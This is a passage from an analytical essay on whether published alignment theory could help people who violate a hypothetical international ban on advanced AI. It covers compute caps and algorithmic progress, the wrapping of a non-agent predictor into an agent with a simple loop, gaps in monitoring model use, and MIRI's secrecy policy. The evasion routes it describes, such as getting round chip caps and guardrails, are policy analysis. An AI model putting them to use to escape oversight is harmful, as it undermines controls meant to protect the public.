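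Christiano and Habryka disagreed less once they compared numbers. In the comments on Christiano's post, Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 percent to that, and estimated that such an increase would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought this money would speed things up three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it was aimed at general AI. That is three to ten weeks on Christiano's conversion, though Habryka also saw some chance of a much larger effect through the race between companies. These are guesses by two interested parties, neither of whom could observe a world without RLHF.

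Another commenter objected that if others would have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little for safety either. Christiano answered that the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. That is a fair reply, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, and he accepted that the two have to be weighed.

Christiano's claim that others would have made the same advance has some support from the history of a related technique, chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he recalls that several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release. Thousands of people were experimenting with similar models and could stumble on the same trick. The argument is much weaker for agent foundations, where only a few dozen theorists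 work. It might take many years for someone else to find an unpublished result, so publishing it could make more difference if it ever proved useful.

### A test borrowed from interpretability

Interpretability researchers study trained networks to find out how they work. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described *induction heads*, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. They argued that this operation explains most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

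Within a year, designers of a competing kind of network had turned the finding into a test. Most language models are transformers, which rely on attention, a mechanism that compares each word with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, so their computation grows almost in proportion to its length, but they were worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tasks to look for the reason in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. In one, the model reads 30 symbols and must recall which symbol followed a special marker. In the other, it must remember several pairs of symbols and give the partner of a given symbol.

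Attention scored 100 percent on the marker task, where random guessing would score 5 percent. Two existing state space models scored 35.6 and 6.8 percent. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could neither remember what followed a particular event nor compare symbols far apart, and they designed a layer called H3 to do both. One part of H3 passes recent symbols along so that the layer can detect the marker, another part stores what came next, and multiplication compares the stored symbols with the current one. H3 scored 100 percent on the marker task and 99.8 percent on the other task.

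The improvement carried over to ordinary text. Among models of about 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the older state space models had perplexities, a measure of prediction error, of 24.9 and 24.0, H3 had 21.0, and a transformer had 20.6. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer with 19.6. Larger hybrids, up to 2.7 billion parameters, also predicted text better than transformers, and hybrid models could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers. *Zoology* (2023), a later paper on recall in efficient language models, cites both the induction-heads research and H3.

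Interpretability contributed by giving the designers a precise account of what their networks lacked and a simple way to check whether they had fixed it. The layer also drew on earlier work on attention, and much of the speedup came from new algorithms that suited the hardware.

Builders could use either of these safety results with little further work. Christiano and his colleagues had a working training method. Olsson and her colleagues described a mechanism inside working networks, and anyone could test for it with a few lines of code. Logical induction gives builders neither a training method nor an easy test.

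### Two histories of technology

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to measure how much basic research contributes to technology, and reached opposite conclusions.

The Department of Defense wanted to know what it had gained from the about $10 billion it spent on research between 1945 and 1963. Its teams compared twenty recent weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris missile and the C-141 transport aircraft, with their predecessors. They identified 710 "events" that had made the improvements possible, each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. According to the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 61 percent of the events were aimed at the needs of a specific system. More than 85 percent of the technological events came after an applications group had defined the problem. An early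 draft concluded that recent undirected research, which aims only to expand knowledge, had contributed very little.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traces the history of five innovations, going back as far as the 1850s: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemistry technique). About 70 percent of the events it identified were research with no practical mission, and such research was most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation.

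Much of the disagreement comes from the period each study covered. Hindsight counted only contributions made after the Second World War, so it covered at most about twenty years. In the TRACES histories, 70 percent of undirected research events were complete twenty years before the innovation, compared with 38 percent of mission-oriented ones. A twenty-year limit would therefore have excluded most of the undirected events and kept most of the others. If all the other events followed the timing of the mission-oriented ones, the limit would have reduced the undirected share of events from 70 percent to about half.

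That is still far more than Hindsight found, so the choice of cases must matter too. Hindsight looked for improvements on earlier equipment that did roughly the same job, while TRACES covered largely new kinds of invention. A violator who wanted to make existing AI agents somewhat better would resemble Hindsight's weapon designers, who mostly needed engineering. Someone trying to replace deep learning would be closer to the inventors in TRACES, and might depend more on old theory.

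The Hindsight report warns against using its figures to dismiss basic science. The figures leave out older knowledge that engineers had learned as students, and the report points out that someone ignorant of wave mechanics or of electrons in solids would have been unlikely to invent the transistor. Information theory, a branch of mathematics, belonged to one of four groups of scientific events that mattered to many of the systems. Most of the research in those groups was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems design engineers faced. Meulemans and colleagues, who start from the failures of current training methods, fit that description better than Altair, who works without experiments and is further from such problems.

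An assessment of capability hazards needs the base rate at which undirected research leads to new technology. Neither study provides it, because both started with successful technologies and traced them back to their sources, which left out the theories that led nowhere. Their results can only be used to estimate how much of a successful technology came from undirected research. Even if every great invention depended on some theorem, the chance that a particular theorem would lead to an invention could still be tiny.

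### Where efficiency gains came from

Researchers have begun to work out which changes produced algorithmic progress in AI, meaning improvements in method that lower the computation needed for a given capability. According to an influential estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, language models needed about 22,000 times less training computation in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for that figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much extra computation it then needed.

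Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues removed mattered little. Each usually saved less than half the computation, and together they saved less than a factor of ten. The large gains came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers multiplied efficiency by an estimated 352 at 2023 scale. Correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from contributed another factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, the study accounts for a gain of about 3,360 times. Because the factors multiply, the study compares them on a logarithmic scale, where the two large changes make up 88 percent of the total and the move to transformers alone makes up 72 percent.

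None of the advances Gundlach and colleagues list came from agent foundations. Christiano, replying to a commenter who blamed alignment researchers for speeding up AI, noted that Google researchers doing ordinary language work introduced transformers. The data-balance correction came from measuring many training runs. Gundlach and colleagues leave a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, which they think may come from better data, better ways of dividing up text, errors in extrapolation, or many small innovations. Even if all of it came from theories of agency, that would be less than a fifth of the total gain on the logarithmic scale. The contribution of theory in a wider sense is harder to isolate, because designers of networks and training methods use a lot of ordinary mathematics, and Gundlach and colleagues do not measure its contribution separately.

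Data may matter more than these figures suggest. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares model designs and data from 2019 with those from about 2025. The 2019 data consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to select text likely to improve a model. Patel and Han attribute most of the gains to data, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also thinks better data may explain most software progress, but warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them nearly tenfold.

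These studies measure the efficiency of initial training, so they are poorly suited to detecting the influence of agent theory. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning, reasoning models and the software that turns a model into an agent. They note that some methods make a model more useful without making its initial training more efficient. Even RLHF would have almost no effect on their measure, however much it improved ChatGPT. The same could be true of a theory that improved planning or cooperation.

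### Secrecy and delay

Some uses of theory would leave no public trace. A company that found a practical version of logical induction would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret. MIRI has kept most of its results private since 2018, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were useless, harmless or powerful. The private results are unlikely to be a random sample, because MIRI was worried about capabilities and so had the most reason to withhold whatever looked most useful for building AI.

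The published theories are also young. In the Hindsight histories, basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a system, and some undirected research took twenty or more. Logical induction is ten years old and functional decision theory is nine. Only AIXI, at twenty-six, has had twenty years, and it has produced toy programs and some theoretical support for designs engineers were already using. That record is mildly reassuring about AIXI but is little evidence about the younger theories.

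Poor results in small tests are weak evidence too. In the smallest comparisons by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was only about eight times as efficient as the LSTM, and most of its advantage appeared at larger scales. A method derived from agent theory could look equally unremarkable in a grid of sixteen squares. The long delays of the 1960s also come from a time when people did all the work of turning ideas into devices. AI systems that write proofs and code could shorten similar delays considerably.

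## How a ban changes the value of theory to violators

A ban can make a theoretical result more valuable to violators by removing the alternatives to it. Suppose a theorist proves that a certain kind of agent can learn to plan with a tenth of the usual computation, but the method works only for systems of modest size and runs badly on chips designed for deep learning's large matrix multiplications. A leading AI company would probably ignore the method today, because it can get the same gain by buying more chips and would have to give up software and skills that took years to build. Under a ban, a violator with a dozen hidden chips could not buy more without attracting attention, and might have no better option than the new method.

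### Scarce computation

An AI system's capability depends roughly on the computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Developers now increase both. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so an idea that quarters the computation needed saves a developer roughly one year of ordinary growth. If a ban caps computation and the cap holds, developers can make progress only by improving efficiency.

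MIRI's draft international agreement shows how quickly this could weaken a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Inspectors would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips worth about $500,000 in total. Smaller clusters could stay unmonitored, partly because they are hard to find and partly to spare hobbyists, few of whom own that many chips. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The cap works because few people would run a secret project for two years to produce one model.

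That protection lasts only while methods stand still. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the two-year job would take eight months for someone who started a year later, and less than a month for someone who started after three years. To keep the original protection, authorities would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster. After $t$ years the limit would be

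$$n(t) = \frac{16}{3^t}$$

The safe number of chips is about 5 after one year, 2 after two, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues mention 8 chips as a possible stricter limit, but at this rate halving the limit gains less than eight months. Once the safe number falls below one, ordinary computers start to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

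A single large advance, unlike a steady decline, might give the authorities no warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, and another advance of that size would immediately cut the safe limit from 16 chips to about 2. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's reduction at a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023, and an advance of that size would cut the limit to about a twentieth of a chip. The risk of such a sudden drop is the main reason the draft restricts some research as well as training.

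### How fast the needed computation falls

The threefold rate is near the middle of a very wide range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply the needed computation halves every six to eight months, or falls about three- to fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measure different things. One covers the computation needed to train language models, and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), tracks the price of running openly available models, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

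Some estimates are lower. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023 works out to a factor of about 2.1 a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives 1.6 when the data and model size stay fixed. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, ranging from 1.1 to 3.2, into one of about 2.5, with half the weight on the price of running models.

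Others are much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score, $C$, and related it to training computation, $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ measures how much the score rises with extra computation, and $b$ measures the quality of the method. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the computation needed for a given score falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. Ho and colleagues put $k$ at 0.168 and $\Delta b$ at 0.297, which gives a factor of about six. But they estimated $k$ from only three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Two of these imply a yearly factor of four or five, and the third implies a factor of 20. The full uncertainty range is 1 to 50.

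The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which finds that the least computation any model has needed to reach a given level of capability halves every two months. This figure depends on the author's subjective weighting of the levels. In the LessWrong comments, one reader called it an overestimate but also thought that threefold a year was too low. They noted that estimates based on initial training leave out later training and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one.

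| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Safe limit after one year (chips) | Years until the limit is below one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 10 | 5.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 0.3 | 0.7 |

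Many violators would be catching up to systems that others had already built, and they could also distil permitted models. The threefold rate is probably too low for them, and Epoch AI likewise thinks the computation needed may fall tenfold a year or more.

But all these rates come from a period when thousands of people worked openly with more chips every year. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent progress came from this growth in computation, because the best methods gain more at larger scales. For very small training runs, they find a total gain of less than a hundredfold between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5 times a year. A cluster of 16 H100s can do much larger runs, reaching 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a little over a week. Gundlach and colleagues use that scale for 2023, so a violator with such a cluster would get most of the transformer's advantage. Finding the transformer's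 successor would be harder, because methods that gain more at larger scales show little of their advantage in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues therefore conclude that limits on computation could slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

A ban would therefore probably slow progress. If it stopped most of the engineering behind past gains but let theorists keep publishing, theory could also account for a larger share of the remaining progress.

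### Methods that need far less computation

A cap on chips makes sense for deep learning, which needs a lot of them. Scher and colleagues name other approaches that might lead to superintelligence, including brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and the older method of programming explicit rules. They expect these approaches to need far less computation and admit that their agreement "would not be robust to" the success of such methods. They think intelligence agencies would notice a large secret project, but a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape detection. They also note that people learn from far less data than current AI systems do, which they take as a sign that more efficient methods exist.

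How much theory could help such a group depends on what intelligence is, which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence rests on a few deep principles and that a small team that understood them could build a mind far more capable than any human. As evidence, he pointed out that only humans have been to the moon, even though human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzees', at three to four times the size, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago.

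Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, similarly argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that researchers may eventually find a learning algorithm like the cortex's, and that it would need very little computation by the standards of today's AI. The cortex looks much the same throughout, although different areas handle vision, language and planning, so he infers that it relies largely on one general learning algorithm. That algorithm can be only so complicated, because the instructions for building it have to fit in the genome along with everything else.

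Hanson thought minds are powerful because they contain many useful parts, mostly knowledge and specialized skills that accumulate slowly. On this view, no single insight would add much. AI would improve as other technologies do, through many small innovations at many firms, and a small secret project would fall behind the rest of the world. He explained humanity's lead over chimpanzees largely by culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier generations learned.

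If Yudkowsky and Byrnes are right, one paper might supply a principle that makes the chip limit irrelevant. Hanson's view implies that a theorem would save a violator little work, because the violator would still have to assemble everything else.

Progress since 2008 partly supports each side. Hanson dismissed the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and language models make that dismissal look mistaken. Most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from one change of architecture. The smaller improvements overlapped, so although the separate gains from all the changes they tested multiply to a factor of 21.7, the combined gain was only 7.9. However, language models need enormous collections of human writing, and developers have gained a great deal by choosing that writing more carefully, which fits well with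 Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content.

A compact theory would not be enough for a violator, who would also need a method that takes little compute. AIXI, for example, can be written in one line, but no computer can run it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is good evidence that efficient methods exist, but evolution found it through a search that nobody could repeat. If people find such a method, they may well not be agent-foundations theorists. Byrnes, for one, expects to learn most from neuroscience. If the compact view is right, every field that studies learning or agency is more dangerous under a ban, especially those that produce working learning algorithms. Within agent foundations, infra-Bayesianism would therefore be a greater concern than decision theory.

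### Turning a permitted predictor into an agent

A violator might not need a new paradigm if a ban leaves strong predictors in legal use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, the best-known proposal for a powerful AI system that is not an agent. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Developers would train it to explain events and never to achieve anything in the world.

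Bengio and colleagues want to use it to speed up science, to help build safer AI, and to act as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an action $a$ causes harm, given the data $D$, and block the action if the risk is too high. The action goes ahead only if

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) < \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest risk that people are willing to accept. Someone else could use the same ability to choose actions. They would pick a goal $G$, ask how likely each available action is to achieve it, and take the best one:

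$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(G \mid a, D)$$

Suppose a predictor is good at forecasting markets. A short program could query it, for each of a hundred possible trades, for the probability that an account will reach a million dollars by the end of the year if that trade is made. The program makes the trade with the highest probability, adds the result to the data, and repeats the process. The predictor has no goal, but together with the program it forms an agent. AIXI is divided into a predictor and a planner in the same way, but its predictor is impossible to compute, while this one is practical.

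Bengio and colleagues propose several safeguards to stop agency from emerging by accident, such as a training objective that does not depend on the system's effects in the real world. These safeguards do less against someone who wants an agent and controls the predictor. Bengio and colleagues expect such people to exist. Some operators might accept the danger for profit or out of malice, and a few would like superintelligent machines to replace humanity.

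The simple loop's serious weakness is that it has too many plans to compare. Ten possible actions at each of twelve steps make a trillion plans. A theory of planning could help narrow them down, but engineers already do this well enough by letting a language model suggest a few sensible actions, giving it tools, and training it further by reinforcement learning. Today's agents came from this kind of engineering and a lot of trial and error, and much of the method is public.

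So the main things a violator would lack for building an agent of the current kind are a strong enough model and the chips to improve it. The draft agreement would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, but an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent the use of the openly released ones.

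Theory would matter more to violators who can't rely on trial and error. A company working openly can run thousands of test agents, see which ones fail, and ask outside researchers for help. A violator in hiding has few chips for such tests, and each agent that acts in the world might reveal the project. If theory could explain in advance why a certain design fails on long plans, or when it meets copies of itself, the violator could skip many of those experiments.

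### AI systems that put theory to use

Scher and colleagues would allow people to keep running existing models. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so monitoring their use was less urgent. They warned that monitoring would become harder if AI kept improving before an agreement came into force.

That judgement is out of date. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, and they can write proofs that a computer can check line by line. They often complete software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and can turn many published algorithms into working code. Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of how long skilled people take to do various software and research tasks. By this measure, the length of the tasks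 that leading models complete in half of their attempts has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

A violator could therefore use a model for the middle steps between a theory and a working agent. To make logical induction practical, for example, a model could use an ordinary computer to test hundreds of smaller sets of traders on toy problems. Monitoring would be difficult even if the model ran in a supervised data centre, because requests to prove something about traders or regret look like harmless mathematics and are much harder to recognize than requests about a pathogen.

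AI assistance is less useful for training a general system, which still requires large amounts of computation. Tadepalli asks whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself if the numbers of chips and human researchers stayed fixed, as they roughly might for a state that broke away from a ban. In his model, AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep them from holding up the rest of the research. The computation needed to run models must also fall fast enough for the fixed stock of chips to support enough AI researchers.

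The second condition is the tighter one in 80 percent of his simulations. He divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort:

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

Acceleration requires a value above 1, meaning that efficiency must more than double each time total research effort doubles. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the value could be above or below 1. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli declines to treat that share as a probability. He suggests that a government trying to slow AI should concentrate on efficiency, since at his central estimate reducing $r_E$ by about 6 percent would prevent the acceleration. If he is right, the most worrying theoretical results are those that reduce the compute needed to run capable models.

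Tadepalli's model leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments, which is the resource a small violator would lack most. The model therefore fits a state that leaves the agreement and keeps its data centres better than it fits a group with 16 chips in a basement. Such a group could still rent permitted models to do its mathematics and programming, and save its own chips for training.

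AI assistance also makes some publications less useful to violators. If a model can rederive a theorem in an afternoon, a violator gains little from finding it in a journal. Knowing which question to work on may then help more than having the proof. A paper that identifies which formal criterion an agent should meet might direct a violator's models to a problem they can solve, even if the paper contains no difficult mathematics.

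If existing models stay in use during a ban, authorities would have to monitor how people use them as well as who trains new ones. Scher and colleagues say that this would become necessary once AI could do a substantial part of AI development, and that the controls would be more invasive than those in their draft. Otherwise, authorities would have to accept that anyone with access to a good model has some of the skills of a research team.

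### The length of a ban

In 2018 Soares argued that the capability hazard of MIRI's work mattered less if deep learning was about to produce general AI, because new ideas about agency would arrive too late to affect capabilities much. They would have more effect if people had a long time to develop them. Some experts now expect AI systems to do nearly all AI research within a few years. If they are right, then by Soares's reasoning a theorem published today has little time to help anyone before that happens.

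A successful ban would give theory the time it needs to find practical use. Scher and colleagues want their ban to last as long as alignment requires, potentially decades. Thirty years would cover the delays between undirected research and its application that were common in the TRACES histories.

A ban would also make theory less valuable to violators in some ways. At present an idea can spread quickly because so many people can try it. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of leading AI companies at around 5,000 and attendance at the main conferences at about 70,000. Under a ban, most of these people would obey the law and find other work. They would no longer test theorists' ideas on large systems and publish what worked, so a violator would have to do that alone. A violator would also have trouble replacing hidden AI chips, which typically last only a few years, if inspectors tracked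 every new chip from the factory.

In the first years of a ban, these effects would probably outweigh the extra time, because losing most of the field's engineers and experiments would slow everything at once. Over decades the balance could change. If a ban cut the yearly improvement in efficiency from threefold to 20 percent, the safe size of an unmonitored cluster would still fall from 16 chips to one in about fifteen years. At 10 percent a year, it would take about twenty-nine years. These rates are only illustrations, since nobody has observed AI research under a ban, but they show that even slow progress would matter if the ban lasted long enough. Enforcement would have to succeed every year of the ban, and published theorems would remain available to violators throughout.

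## MIRI's policy of keeping research private by default

The simplest precaution against a capability hazard is to leave the result unpublished, because nobody can take back a theorem once it is in print. In 2018, when no ban on general AI agents was in force, MIRI voluntarily adopted this precaution for most of its research.

### The rule and the research it covered

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that research there would be "nondisclosed-by-default". He wrote that most results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the practice at most research institutes, where a scientist needs a reason to withhold a finding.

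The policy allowed research to be released later. Soares thought that useful findings would eventually have to reach the people who build AI, and MIRI kept the option of sharing a result with a few trusted groups without making it public. But he said it can take a long time to see where an insight leads, so the delays might be very long. He admitted that waiting also leaves others less time to build on a result and may lead someone to waste effort rediscovering it.

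The largest project under the rule was a research programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. One aim was to find new low-level foundations for optimization, as a transparent alternative to gradient descent. Developers can't easily tell how a network trained by gradient descent works, and MIRI thought that such systems would stay too opaque to align. MIRI also looked for kinds of thinking that a machine could do transparently without relying on the hand-written rules of early AI, and planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet set up on a computer.

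Benya Fallenstein had started a forerunner of the programme about three years before the announcement, and the new ideas came from her, Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's earlier theory had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but the new programme could also use good engineers. They wrote software to test the theorists' intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

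If the research had succeeded, it would have been more useful to someone violating the ban than logical induction is, and MIRI would already have written some of the code. But Soares didn't expect practical results soon, such as new algorithms that could distinguish cat pictures from other pictures, and he guessed that most outsiders would consider the work purely academic.

In its update for that year, MIRI (2020) reported that most of its work outside the 2017 programme was also nondisclosed by default, and warned that its public output did not represent its research as a whole. Staff revealed little even in informal settings. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), Buck Shlegeris invited questions from anyone on a public forum, but described his private work only as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and programming things related to it.

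### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Soares gave five reasons for the rule, and three of them would apply even to research that could never be dangerous.

One reason for the policy was that half-formed ideas are of little use to other people. MIRI's research aimed at "deconfusion", its term for making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Soares gave the example of infinity. At ten he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty he could think clearly about such questions because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians worked out.

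Soares thought that concepts like these spread quickly once someone has finished them, but hardly at all before. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI was still at the stage of the notes, and people who read its papers often misunderstood why it had done the work. But the example also counts against him, because Maxwell arrived at his equations by reading Faraday.

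Soares gave speed and focus as two more reasons for keeping research private. He believed that AI might soon become catastrophically dangerous, so he wanted his staff to do new research and spend less time explaining it. He had recently solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an agent can trust the successors it builds, and he promised a paper on it soon, "Or, at least, eventually". Focus mattered less to him, but he thought researchers who expect an audience spend effort imagining how their work will look. He compared them to start-up founders who find it easier to develop a product in private.

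The capability hazard was another reason for the policy. Soares could not tell in advance whether a theory of alignment would be as harmless as interval arithmetic or as useful to AI developers as probability theory, so he preferred to withhold insights until their consequences were clearer.

MIRI had worried about this before 2018. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and president of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills, recalled that MIRI tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. She found this striking because the work contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She did not describe how MIRI checked. MIRI took similar care with timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. Nothing in the ten years since logical induction was released suggests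 that publishing it was a mistake, so the worry seems to have been excessive in that case.

Soares's remaining reason was that researchers think better if they can have an idea first and judge its safety later. Someone who works in public has to ask whether each new idea might help people build dangerous AI, which takes hours of thought about distant consequences. According to Soares, many MIRI researchers, himself included, had therefore begun to avoid having ideas that might be dangerous. He thought they were avoiding a wide area that might contain most of the deep insights they were looking for, because researchers who look only for ideas that are certainly safe also miss the many that are probably safe. Under the new rule, a researcher could discuss an idea with colleagues straight away, and MIRI would assess its danger only if someone wanted to release it more widely.

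His evidence came from "closed" retreats and rooms, where participants knew that nothing would leave the group without a tedious approval process and everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there and had wider-ranging discussions.

These reports come from people who already believed in the danger, and the retreats differed from ordinary work in ways other than secrecy. Two years later, MIRI wrote that small research retreats seemed to produce an unusual number of productive conversations, and attributed much of this to their novelty and fixed length. Many staff noticed some of the same benefits when the pandemic sent them to live and work together in the countryside. Secrecy may have helped, but Soares offered no comparison with retreats that were equally secluded but not secret.

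Only the capability hazard would give a government a reason to stop theorists from publishing. The other considerations are reasons for a research group to keep its own work private, and a group that works better in public could reasonably decide to publish.

### What secrecy cost

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, since outsiders would have fewer chances to work with it. Researchers elsewhere would be unable to use its insights and would give it less criticism and advice. Donors would have less to judge it by. Keeping secrets would also take administrative effort and strain relationships. He hoped to offset some of the damage to hiring, was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, and expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full. He still predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research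 overall. He explained that MIRI had not adopted it years earlier because it had depended more on outreach then and had been more constrained by funding.

Hiring seems to have held up. At the end of 2017, MIRI set a goal of adding about ten research staff within two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, with a ninth due in February, as MIRI (2019) reported at the start of that year's fundraiser. It found candidates partly through four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists and grants that let programmers spend three months studying machine learning. However, about half of the two years came before MIRI announced the policy, and the hiring figures leave out anyone who decided not to apply.

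The loss to other researchers is harder to measure. In the LessWrong discussion of the announcement, a student planning a dissertation on related problems, including corrigibility, said it would be frustrating to spend years rediscovering something MIRI already knew. Another reader pointed out that people learn the field from published work, so a group that stops publishing also stops training the people it will want to hire in five years. That reader suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe.

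The effect on donations is easier to trace, though its size is uncertain. The campaign that followed the announcement raised $951,817 from 348 donors, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). A year later MIRI aimed for $1 million and received $601,120, about 37 percent less than the year before. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists the nondisclosure policy among eight possible causes. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy, or that they couldn't compare MIRI with other charities without more published research. A review of AI safety organizations written for donors prominently featured the same complaints.

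MIRI did not know how much each cause had contributed. Besides secrecy, the causes included the low price of cryptocurrency, a change in American tax law, fewer offers to match donations, and chance, since one to four large gifts strongly affect each year's total. Donations had already fallen much further from 2017, when the fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, to 2018. Secrecy is unlikely to explain most of that earlier fall, because the policy was new in 2018 and cryptocurrency had been much more valuable the year before.

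Small donors also paid for little of MIRI's work. The 2019 campaign would have covered about a twelfth of its 2020 spending of slightly more than $7.4 million. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter. An institute that relies on many small donors could lose much more funding under the same policy. A large foundation can ask to speak with researchers in confidence, but someone giving a few hundred dollars has to rely on published work or on trust.

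### The failure of the 2017 programme

In December 2019 MIRI said the programme was making steady progress, but it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether it had failed because they carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. Progress had been too slow for the time he thought remained. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the programme, and others moved to different experiments.

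Soares had predicted a different outcome for a policy meant to speed up research. This does not prove him wrong, because the programme was ambitious and might have gone even more slowly in public. However, secrecy removed one way of finding out what was wrong. If the work had been public, an outside expert might have noticed any flaw in the theory in 2018, or another team could have tried again if the execution was at fault. Because MIRI published no technical account, outsiders cannot now tell whether the theory or the execution was to blame.

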